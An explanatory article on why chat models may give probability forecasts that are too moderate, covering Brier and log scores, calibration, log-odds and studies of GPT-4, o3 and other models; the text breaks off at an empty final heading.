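# Hedging in language model forecasts: why chat models favour moderate probabilities

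## Probability forecasts and the claim that chat models hedge

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. Weather services and bookmakers have long published such forecasts, and in the last few years researchers have begun asking chat models for them too. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large language model that a developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

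A common complaint about chat models as forecasters is that they hedge, meaning that they state probabilities closer to 50% than their own evidence supports. For example, a model might answer 70% when its evidence supports 90%. The complaint is hard to check on any one event because the outcome doesn't reveal what the right probability was. If a model gives 70% and the event happens, 70% could still have been too low, exactly right, or too high. Checking for hedging therefore requires looking at many forecasts together.

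### Questions and scores

Most of this research uses yes-or-no questions with a deadline. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example: will Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, lift off before 1 May 2023? To count, the rocket had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern time on 30 April. The question opened on 17 April, the day a frozen valve stopped a launch attempt, and resolved (got its final answer) as Yes on 20 April. Anyone forecasting on 18 April had to estimate a single probability from the launch licence, the valve problem and a tweet from Elon Musk about retrying in a few days.

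Such questions come from forecasting sites like Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and from prediction markets, where they trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 80 cents, the price amounts to a forecast of 80%. Chat models get the question in a prompt, often with some news articles. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires a number between 0 and 1 "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES", with the base rate (how often such events happen in general) as the fallback for a model that cannot answer. These instructions forbid a refusal but still allow an answer of 0.5.

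The Brier score measures how accurate forecasts were once the outcomes are known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No, averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, includes a forecast by OpenAI's model o3. The model gave a probability of 0.6 that the total return of an index of US corporate bonds would be higher on 20 August 2024 than on 21 July. The answer was Yes, so the Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the answer had been No, the score would have been 0.36. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

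The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The bond forecast scores −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the outcome had been No, it would have scored −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. A forecast of 50% scores 0.69 either way.

The log score penalises extremely confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives an event a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its worst possible value of 1, and raising the forecast to 99.9% barely changes it. The same change raises the log score from 4.6 to 6.9. At 100% the log score is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average, however good their other forecasts are. The economist Reinhard Selten thought this absurd, and objected to treating a wrong claim of impossibility as "an unforgivable sin".

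### Why honesty is the best policy under both scores

The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) explains the idea as a game in which a forecaster quotes a probability, learns the outcome and receives a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by quoting the probability they believe.

For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p but states x. The expected score is

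p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on x, and the squared term is zero only at x = p, so any forecast other than p makes the expected score worse. For the log score, the expected penalty is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and setting its slope to zero again gives x = p.

Not every score encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose the penalty is the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60%, but only 0.40 for saying 100%, so this score encourages exaggeration.

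Even with a proper score, a leaderboard that rewards only first place gives entrants a reason to make extreme forecasts rather than hedge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a toy example in which a biased coin is flipped many times. It lands on one side two times out of three, but nobody knows which side. Before any flips, the honest forecast for each one is 50%, which earns an average log score of 0.69, where lower is better. A rival who always forecasts two-thirds heads will average about 0.64 if the coin favours heads and about 0.87 if it favours tails. If a third entrant always forecasts two-thirds tails, the honest forecaster will almost always come second.

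### Log-odds and calibration plots

Percentages are an awkward scale for this subject because they compress differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% changes a forecast very little, while going from 99% to 100% changes it from "very likely" to "cannot fail". Log-odds spread out the ends of the scale. The log-odds of a probability p are given by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 0.41 at 60%, 1.73 at 85%, 2.94 at 95%, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. Probabilities below 50% mirror these values with a minus sign, so 40% is about −0.41. Log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 100% and fall without limit as it approaches 0%.

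Evidence is also additive on the log-odds scale. By Bayes' rule, a clue that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't adds ln 3, about 1.1, to the log-odds, whatever the starting forecast. That moves a 50% forecast to 75%, but a 95% forecast only to a little over 98%. A difference of a few percentage points near 0% or 100% can therefore reflect a lot of evidence.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the observed frequencies of the events. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. To check calibration, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and count how many of the events in each group happened. A calibration plot, or reliability diagram, shows stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on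 the diagonal.

Hedging produces underconfidence, which makes a calibration curve steeper than the diagonal. The curve crosses the diagonal near the middle. To the right of the crossing, the points sit above the diagonal because events happen more often than forecast. Events given an 80% chance might happen 90% of the time, for example. To the left, the points sit below the diagonal, and events given a 20% chance might happen only 10% of the time. Overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal.

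These plots are noisy when the groups are small. If a calibrated forecaster says 80% twenty times, 18 or more of the events will happen about one time in five by luck alone. Calibration also isn't the same as skill. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that a calibrated forecast may still fail to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the questions in a set resolve Yes, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, because they lack resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from events that don't.

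### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. The usual training penalty is the log score, applied to words instead of events. The resulting model can continue any text but is a poor assistant, so developers next use instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chat model toward answers that rate highly. Harmlessness training, which some papers call safety training, teaches the model to refuse or soften harmful answers, and it often overlaps with RLHF. RLHF and harmlessness training are the stages suspected of causing hedging. Reasoning models such as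 o3 go through further reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers, and learn to write out long reasoning before they reply. Some model families include versions from different stages, which allows researchers to compare them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

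The training stages after pretraining don't normally score a model on the probabilities it states for future events. Pretraining is only indirectly relevant because it trains the model to predict the next word, and the probability that the next word is "70" is not the probability of rain in a forecast that says "70%".

### Two versions of the claim

The claim that chat models hedge can mean two things. One is that their forecasts are pulled toward 50%. Alur and colleagues give the example of a forecast of 0.6 for an event whose true probability is 0.85. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can observe a true probability.

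Models also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. The same report describes models giving 0.95 to events that are certain, with justifications like "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe." Its worked example is a question about whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50 metre freestyle world record a month later. o3 estimated that, because the record had stood for 14 years, it had roughly a 0.13% chance of falling in any given week. It then allowed for big competitions and for how Wikipedia might report things, and wrote that it was lowering its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against the unknowns. The record stood, but the Paris Olympics fell within that month, so a forecast somewhat short of certainty was reasonable. o3's stated reason for the last one-point cut is the clearest sign of hedging.

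The report's other example, the bond forecast, is weaker evidence of hedging. o3 put the historical base rate at about 61%, started from 62% and settled on 60%. The index did rise, but events forecast at 60% should happen more often than not. Nothing in the reasoning suggests that o3 began with a much higher estimate, such as 85%, and lowered it out of caution.

Which of the two versions of hedging is larger depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Reporting 0.85 as 0.6 moves the forecast by 25 percentage points and lowers its log-odds from 1.73 to 0.41. Reporting 0.999 as 0.95 moves the forecast by only about five points but lowers its log-odds from 6.91 to 2.94, a drop three times as large.

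A model can also avoid extreme probabilities with little sign of pulling its other forecasts towards the middle. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave models news and current market prices, then compared their forecasts with those prices. Meta's Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities close to 1, even when the market did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed nearer to the market. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to fit the pattern of avoiding only the extremes, because it sometimes went slightly above the market in the range around 0.5 to 0.6 and fell below it mostly at high probabilities. However, the comparison covers only markets that resolved Yes. A model that gave lower probabilities to everything would appear just as reluctant to approach 1 in those markets, and would look fairly accurate on markets that resolved No.

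### Hedging in words

Chat models also hedge in the everyday sense, by writing "possibly" and "it depends" and listing factors that could change the outcome. This is separate from giving moderate probabilities, since a model can forecast 97% after three paragraphs of caveats or 55% with none. A Brier score uses only the number. Turning the words into numbers doesn't work well, because people attach widely varying probabilities to the same expression, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes from more than half a century of research.

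*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found that a model can describe an event's likelihood accurately and still hedge about how certain the prediction is. The researchers gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. Each model had to pick one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was, which depended on how tightly the 100 estimates clustered. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for keeping its likelihood phrases in line with the numbers, and its choices were on average within 0.08 of the values that experts attach to those phrases. It scored only 0.37 on certainty because, like the other eight models, it chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" however tightly the estimates clustered. A different measure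 of spread raised the certainty score to 0.57, so the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight.

The experiment also depends on the distinction between how likely an event is and how sure a forecaster is of that probability. One of the prompts in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* elicits both. Someone can be completely sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, so a moderate probability isn't a hedge if the evidence supports it.

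A model's hedge words give some indication of whether its answer is correct, but they are imprecise. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on difficult exam questions and had another model grade the hedging language in the answers. Those grades matched the models' correctness better than the numerical confidence scores the models gave. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared hedge phrases with the models' consistency. They put the same question to a model repeatedly and counted how often its other answers contradicted a given sentence. Across 13 models, consistency was much the same whichever hedge phrase was used. Much of the apparent stability in how the phrases ranked from one set of questions to another came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell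 from 0.86 to 0.39.

Both of those studies concern a model's confidence in its responses to questions that already have answers. The usual worry there is overconfidence, but a model can be overconfident in its exam answers and still give probabilities that are too moderate when it forecasts next month's election.

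## What hedging costs in Brier and log score

Hedging worsens a forecaster's average score under both rules, by an amount that follows from their formulas. Below, q is the probability that the evidence supports and p is the probability that the forecaster states.

### The expected penalty

The proof that the Brier score is proper already contains the penalty for hedging. In the letters used here, the expected score is

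(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event, so even an honest forecaster with the same evidence cannot avoid it. Hedging adds the other term, (p − q)².

For the log score, an honest forecaster expects −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), while one who states p expects −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The difference between the two is the penalty for hedging:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

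Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else.

A forecaster who says 60% when the evidence supports 85% adds a penalty of 0.0625 (0.25²) to an unavoidable expected Brier score of 0.1275, and about 0.149 to an unavoidable expected log score of 0.423. One who says 90% when the evidence supports 99% adds only 0.0081 to the Brier score, but adds about 0.071 to the log score, more than doubling the 0.056 expected for a forecaster who said 99%. The first forecaster's penalty is nearly eight times the second's under the Brier score, but only about twice the second's under the log score.

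*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains the log penalty in terms of money, using Kelly betting, a rule for choosing what fraction of your money to stake so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. On an even-money bet that wins with probability q, the fraction is 2q − 1. If the bets win 85% of the time, the right stake is 70% of the bank, which then grows by about 31% per bet (as a geometric average). A bettor who hedges to 60% stakes only 20%, and the bank grows by about 13% per bet. The difference between the two growth rates, measured in logarithms, is the log penalty of 0.149 above.

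### A worked set of questions

Real question sets mix near-certainties with open questions. Suppose the evidence supports 97% or 3% on 60% of the questions in a set, and 70% or 30% on the other 40%. A forecaster who reports these probabilities would average about 0.1015 in Brier score and 0.325 in log score.

A hedging forecaster then divides all the log-odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73, the reverse of the correction that Alur and colleagues apply to their system's forecasts. This lowers 97% to 88% and 70% to 62%, and raises low probabilities symmetrically. The average Brier score rises by 0.0073, or 7%, and the average log score by 0.037, or 11%.

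Is 0.0073 a lot? On ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 run a year later. The hedging loss in the worked set is about half of that year's improvement. This is a rough comparison, since ForecastBench has a different mix of questions and adjusts its scores for difficulty. But a loss of that size would matter near the top of the table. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. (The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.)

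Near-certain questions account for more of the loss from hedging under the log score than under the Brier score. Under the Brier score, the loss is 0.0078 on each 97% question and 0.0064 on each 70% question, so the near-certain questions account for 65% of the total, not much more than their 60% share of the set. Under the log score, the losses are 0.052 and 0.014, and the near-certain questions account for 85% of the total.

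The same division by the square root of 3 gives these penalties at other points on the scale:

| Evidence supports | Forecaster states | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.0017 | 0.004 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.0064 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 69% | 0.0121 | 0.031 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.0143 | 0.050 |
| 97% | 88% | 0.0078 | 0.052 |
| 99% | 93% | 0.0031 | 0.039 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.014 |

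The Brier penalty is largest when the evidence supports about 88%, and the log penalty when it supports about 95%. This fits with Alur and colleagues' corrections of real forecasts, which lowered the Brier score most for forecasts that started between 0.6 and 0.8 or between 0.2 and 0.4. Forecasts closer to 0 or 1 had little to gain. The researchers point out that raising a correct forecast from 0.995 to 0.999 improves its Brier score by only 0.000024.

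All of this assumes a forecaster who shrinks every forecast by the same factor. Another forecaster might report moderate probabilities honestly but refuse to go above 95% or below 5%. If the evidence in the worked set supported 99.9% or 0.1% on the near-certain questions, and the other questions stayed the same, this refusal would raise the average log score by 11%, as much as before, but the average Brier score by less than 2%. Someone who looks only at Brier scores could easily miss this hedging.

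### Why the scores differ near 0% and 100%

The reason is how fast each penalty grows as the stated probability moves away from the supported one. For the Brier score, the rate is twice the size of the error anywhere on the scale. For the log score, Machete (2011) derives in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that the rate is the size of the error divided by p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. That divisor is 0.25 at 50%, about 0.01 at 99% and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so an error of a given size adds more to the penalty as the stated probability nears 0% or 100%.

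For small errors this leads to a simple approximation, which MacKay derives from the curvature of the scores. The Brier penalty is always (p − q)², and the log penalty is roughly (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)). For a tiny error, the log penalty is therefore about twice the Brier penalty at 50% and about fifty times the Brier penalty at 99%. The approximation breaks down for bigger errors. When a forecast moves from 99% to 90%, the log penalty is only about nine times the Brier penalty, because the divisor grows as the forecast moves toward 50%.

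Suppose the evidence puts an event at 0.1% and a cautious forecaster says 2%. The Brier penalty is 0.019², or about 0.0004, which is less than a tenth of the penalty for saying 62% instead of 70%. The log penalty is about 0.016, slightly more than for that 62% forecast. The Brier penalty depends on the gap between the two probabilities, which is 1.9 percentage points, while the log penalty also depends on their ratio, which is twenty to one.

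Earthquake forecasters constantly face this problem because most of their probabilities are tiny. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, use a true probability of 0.001, chosen to resemble the estimated chance of a strong earthquake in the days before the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy. Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero does better on average than any forecast above 0.002, including 0.003. Under the log score, a forecast of zero is infinitely bad on average, while a forecast of 0.003 scores only about 0.0009 worse than the true probability.

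The Brier score is proper, so the true probability has the best expected score, even at 0.1%. *The problem with the Brier score* therefore goes too far when it concludes from examples like this that the Brier score encourages very small or zero probabilities, and that nobody should use it to calibrate forecasts. Its criticism is valid for comparisons between two forecasts that are both wrong, where the Brier score can give the more dangerous one the better score.

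### Overconfidence costs more in log score

In the reverse of the 99% example, the evidence supports 90% and the forecaster says 99%. The Brier penalty is again 0.0081, because squaring removes the direction of the error. The log penalty is about 0.144, twice the 0.071 penalty for hedging.

When the evidence supports 90%, saying 99% worsens the expected log score by 0.144, while saying 81% worsens it by only 0.031. Both worsen the expected Brier score by 0.0081. Machete proves that when two forecasts miss by the same amount on either side of a probability other than 50%, the one closer to certainty has the worse expected log score. Even a much larger cautious error can have a smaller log score penalty. Saying 68% in the same case worsens the expected log score by 0.136, slightly less than saying 99% does, although its Brier penalty is six times as large.

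This lopsidedness comes from the choice of score. Machete shows that the spherical score, a less common proper rule, instead gives the overconfident forecast a slightly better expected score. The choice can also matter for training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b with five different proper scores as the reward. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the version trained on the log score had the best log score, even though honest forecasts are optimal under both.

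The log penalty is infinite when a forecast of 0% or 100% turns out to be wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency came third in Brier score, with 0.184, ahead of Trinity College Dublin with 0.193, but the Korean agency's average log score was infinite.

People also often give forecasts of 0% or 100%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) studied 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, and found that 19% were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers had to change those forecasts before they could calculate log scores. Metaculus avoids the problem by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

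### The case for leaving room for the unforeseen

A forecaster rarely knows q. It has only a raw estimate, which may be wrong, and treating that estimate as exact is risky because the log score penalises forecasts that are too extreme more than forecasts that are too moderate. Suppose that when a forecaster's first impression is 99%, the evidence really supports 99% half the time and 90% the other half, and the forecaster can't tell which. Compared with knowing the right probability each time, always saying 99% loses 0.072 per question in expected log score, and always saying 90% loses 0.036. The best choice is the average, 94.5%, which loses 0.022.

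The best choice under the Brier score is also 94.5%. Both scores are proper, so neither gives the forecaster a reason to go lower. They differ in how much they penalise a forecaster that fails to make the adjustment. A forecaster that lowers 99% to 94.5% because of its past mistakes isn't hedging in the sense used here, since those mistakes are part of its evidence, but it would be hedging if it said 90%.

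If a gambler thinks that even-money bets will win 85% of the time, under Kelly's rule they stake 70% of their bank on each one. If the bets actually win 60% of the time, the bank shrinks by about 15% per bet, even though every bet is in the gambler's favour. MacKay notes that many people who use the rule stake only a fixed fraction of what it recommends. They can do this without changing their probabilities, and anyone who uses a forecast can be cautious in the same way. A reader given an honest 97% can still prepare for the other 3%, but a reader given a hedged 88% can't tell that the evidence supported 97%.

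How much room should a forecaster leave for mistakes that it can't identify? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula. Let s be the chance that the argument behind the estimate is sound, u the probability that this argument gives for the event, and v the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then

su + (1 − s)v.

In their example, a scientific report gives the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

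The formula also applies to events that look nearly certain. Suppose a model's reasoning supports 99.9%, but there is a 2% chance that it has misread the question or missed a crucial piece of news, in which case the event's probability is 50%. The model's honest forecast is then 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 98.9%.

The same allowance has little effect in the middle of the scale, where it moves a forecast of 85% to 84.3%. To go from 85% to 60%, the model would need a 71% chance that its reasoning was worthless, in which case it should not have started at 85%. Going from 99.9% to 95% requires a chance of about 10%, which is at least imaginable for a hard question with poor sources. The argument from the unforeseen can therefore justify some caution near the ends of the scale, but not a strong pull toward 50%.

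Even for probabilities near 0% or 100%, the argument has limits. The right forecast depends heavily on how likely the event would be if the reasoning were wrong, and assuming 50% is often too pessimistic. Swimming records seldom fall in any given month, so a forecaster who got the details of the César Cielo question wrong should still have expected the record to stand. A model may also count the same doubt twice, by lowering its estimate for possible surprises and then subtracting another point to be safe, as o3 may have done when it cut its forecast from 98% to 97%. A second, independent line of evidence justifies moving the forecast back toward 0% or 100%. If two independent arguments each have a 2% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.04%.

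### How far from the ends?

The infinite log penalty is a good reason never to forecast 0% or 100%. MacKay notes that statisticians call this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken". But a forecaster can follow the rule by stopping just short of certainty. Stopping at 99.9%, as Metaculus requires, loses at most 0.001 in log score on an event that was certain, while stopping at 95% loses 0.051. Fear of an infinite penalty can't explain why a model would choose 95% over 99.9%, since the penalty is finite at both.

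Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that going from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. So 99.9% has the better expected log score only when the true probability is above about 99.6%, compared with about 99.45% for the Brier score. A forecaster therefore needs somewhat more evidence to justify 99.9% under the log score, but should still say 99.9% with that evidence.

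Friedman and colleagues tested whether real forecasters have that evidence by rounding the tournament forecasts. In one version they divided the scale into seven equal bins and replaced each forecast with the middle of its bin, so everything from 86% to 100% became about 93%, and everything from 0% to 14% became about 7%. This resembles hedging at the ends of the scale, although it also makes some forecasts, such as 88%, more extreme.

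For the superforecasters, here the top 2% of participants each year, rounding forecasts in the two outermost bins made Brier scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. The median log score got 55% worse. These forecasters had good reason to use the ends of the scale. Across all forecasters, rounding the outermost forecasts made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median. It also improved the log score by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. Many ordinary participants had evidently been too sure of themselves near the ends of the scale, and rounding helped them, at least on the log score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does.

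A rule like "never go above 95%" makes sense for a forecaster whose 99% forecasts come true only 95% of the time. If those forecasts come true 99% of the time, the rule throws away information and can badly hurt the forecaster's score.

### When 0.1% and 3% look alike

When a forecaster lumps together all unlikely events, the effect on other people depends on how they use the forecasts. Suppose a company can spend $10,000 on a precaution that would prevent a $1 million loss. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1%. The company should therefore pay if the chance is 3%, which makes the expected loss $30,000, but not if it is 0.1%, which makes the expected loss $1,000.

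If the forecaster reports both risks as 2%, the company takes both precautions and wastes $9,000 on the smaller risk. If the forecaster reports both as 0.5%, the company takes neither, which leaves it $20,000 worse off on average for the larger risk. If the forecaster reported 2% for each of a thousand risks of 0.1%, the company would spend $10 million to prevent expected losses of $1 million. A company for which the precaution is worthwhile only above 20% would lose nothing from reports of either 2% or 0.5%.

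Dimitriadis and colleagues use thresholds like these to explain what a proper score measures. Any proper score is a weighted average of the losses of decision-makers with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those between 0.1% and 3% get less than 3% of the total weight. The log score weights a threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which makes the weight of any range equal to its length in log-odds. The range from 0.1% to 3% therefore counts about as much as the range from 3% to 50%. For this reason, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to people who need to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

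If the two kinds of risk are equally common, a forecaster who can't or won't separate them does best by reporting 1.55% for both. Compared with reporting 0.1% and 3% correctly, this worsens the log score by about 0.009 per question and the Brier score by about 0.0002. The company with the 1% threshold would take precautions against every risk, wasting money on the half that are only 0.1% likely.

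## Telling hedging from lack of information

A forecaster who knows only how often similar events happen should forecast that base rate, which is 50% if half of them happen. A model that gives moderate probabilities to most questions might therefore be hedging, or it might have little information. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone, but comparing them with the outcomes gives a partial answer.

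### Two forecasters with the same numbers

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast 1,000 events, half of which happen. Both say 70% for 500 of the events and 30% for the rest, so charts of their forecasts would look identical. Ana has read little and reports what she believes, and 70% of the events she puts at 70% happen. Ben has read a lot, and his evidence supports 90% and 10%, but he says 70% and 30% to be safe.

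| | Ana (knows little) | Ben (hedges) |
|---|---|---|
| Events given 70% that happen | 70% | 90% |
| Events given 30% that happen | 30% | 10% |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Log score | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Brier score after stretching | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Log score after stretching | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The simplest test for hedging is whether the outcomes are more lopsided than the stated probabilities, as they are for Ben but not for Ana. Ben still has much better scores than Ana, so you can't tell from a score alone whether a forecaster is hedging.

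The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions (0.25 when half the events happen), minus resolution, plus calibration error. Ana's score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0, and Ben's is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.04. Ben could remove his calibration error by relabelling his forecasts. Ana has no calibration error, so she could improve only by learning more about the events.

The last two rows of the table show a second test, which multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by a fixed factor, here 2.6. This turns 70% into 90% and 30% into 10%. Ben's scores improve a lot, but Ana's get worse, and her log score ends up worse than the 0.69 she would have got by always saying 50%.

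The stretching has to improve forecasts on new questions, because a factor chosen with hindsight can always be made to fit the old ones. For example, if events that Ana puts at 70% happen 70% of the time in the long run, 17 of the first 20 could still happen by luck. Raising her future 70% forecasts to 85% because of that result would worsen their expected Brier score by 0.0225.

A third test measures how much forecasts move as evidence arrives. An honest forecaster's best guess of their next forecast is their current one, because otherwise they would already have changed it. The squared changes in a forecast, including the final jump to 0 or 1, therefore add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the starting forecast. If Ana and Ben both began at 50%, their totals should average 0.25. Ana's first move contributes 0.04 and her final jump averages 0.21, for a total of 0.25. Ben's contribute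 0.04 and 0.13, for a total of only 0.17, because he moved too little when he read the news.

### What these tests can miss

Some hedging doesn't show up in calibration. A forecaster might say 10% for every unlikely event, even though the evidence supports 1% for half of them and 19% for the others. Events given 10% would still happen 10% of the time, so moving the forecasts further from 50% wouldn't improve them. The forecasts lose resolution, but the record is the same as that of someone who couldn't tell the two kinds of event apart. To detect this hedging, a researcher needs evidence besides forecasts and outcomes, such as the model's written reasoning or the forecasts of a better forecaster who had the same information.

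Underconfidence can also appear without hedging. For example, averaging several honest forecasts can produce it, because the average doesn't account for how much separate evidence the forecasters had between them.

A model can also lean toward one answer instead of toward 50%. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2 on events from Google's internal prediction market. They asked for the probability of each event, then reworded the event as its opposite and asked again. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they averaged about 25% and 60%. A pull toward 50% would have left the sum at 100%, so PaLM 2 was leaning toward low numbers.

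The lean helped PaLM 2's score because most of the events didn't happen. Its Brier score was 0.122, slightly better than the market's 0.133. When the researchers gave equal weight to events that did and didn't happen, the market did better, with 0.175 to PaLM 2's 0.196. But the published scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened, so a forecaster who knew nothing else should have said 25%, while 50% would have earned the best reweighted score. The reworded questions are therefore better evidence of a bias.

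### GPT-4 in a human tournament

Schoenegger and Park's *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) reports one of the first contests between a chat model and human forecasters. They entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and had 843 participants. They analysed its answers to the 23 yes-or-no questions, on topics such as a strike by US car workers and India's attempt to land a rover on the moon. They prompted GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster and consider base rates, and gave it the background text from Metaculus, but it couldn't search for news. It made one forecast per question, which they compared with the crowd's median at the end of the same day.

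Over 23 questions, GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. GPT-4 was on the right side of 50% on 16 questions, and the crowd on 22. The researchers couldn't statistically distinguish GPT-4's accuracy from that of always saying 50%, but 23 questions are too few to show that its forecasts were worthless. The spread of its scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28, which ranges from decent forecasting to worse than always saying 50%.

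Schoenegger and Park suspected that RLHF had drawn GPT-4's forecasts toward 50%, so they compared the spread of its forecasts with the crowd's. The standard deviation was about 21 percentage points for GPT-4 and 29 for the crowd. A test for unequal spread around 50% found no significant difference (p = 0.47), and they concluded that their data didn't support the idea. A significant difference wouldn't have confirmed it either, because GPT-4 had less information than the crowd, so its forecasts should have been less spread out even without hedging.

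The paper's summary figures allow a rough version of the stretching test. If we multiply every forecast's distance from 50% by c, GPT-4's average Brier score becomes about

0.25 + 0.048c² − 0.098c.

Here 0.048 is the mean squared distance of GPT-4's forecasts from 50%, and 0.098 is the value that gives the observed score of 0.20 when c = 1. The lowest score comes at c ≈ 1.02, so stretching GPT-4's forecasts would have barely improved its score. The same calculation gives about 1.45 for the crowd, so on these questions the humans' forecasts were too moderate for how often they were right. This suggests that GPT-4's forecasts were moderate because it knew little, but the evidence is weak because there were so few questions and c was fitted to the same outcomes used to judge it.

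A larger and cruder experiment found that GPT-4's forecasts weren't moderate enough. The blogger dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market site where anyone can post a question. Many of the answers were 40%, 50% or 60%. Yet events that GPT-4 put at 20% happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it put at 80% happened about 60–75% of the time. Stretching these forecasts away from 50% would have made them even more overconfident.

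Some of the Manifold questions gave GPT-4 too little information to make a useful forecast. One consisted only of the word "stonk", for which 0.5 is a good answer. Others were about whether the person who posted them would reach an airport on time. GPT-4 was especially badly calibrated on personal questions like these, but well calibrated on sports. A commenter under the post looked at the forecasts from the Metaculus tournament, which bunched around 60%, and said GPT-4 seemed "tuned to be mealy-mouthed". It may be tuned to sound noncommittal, but its 60% forecasts would still be overconfident if they came true only half the time.

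### A system that reads the news

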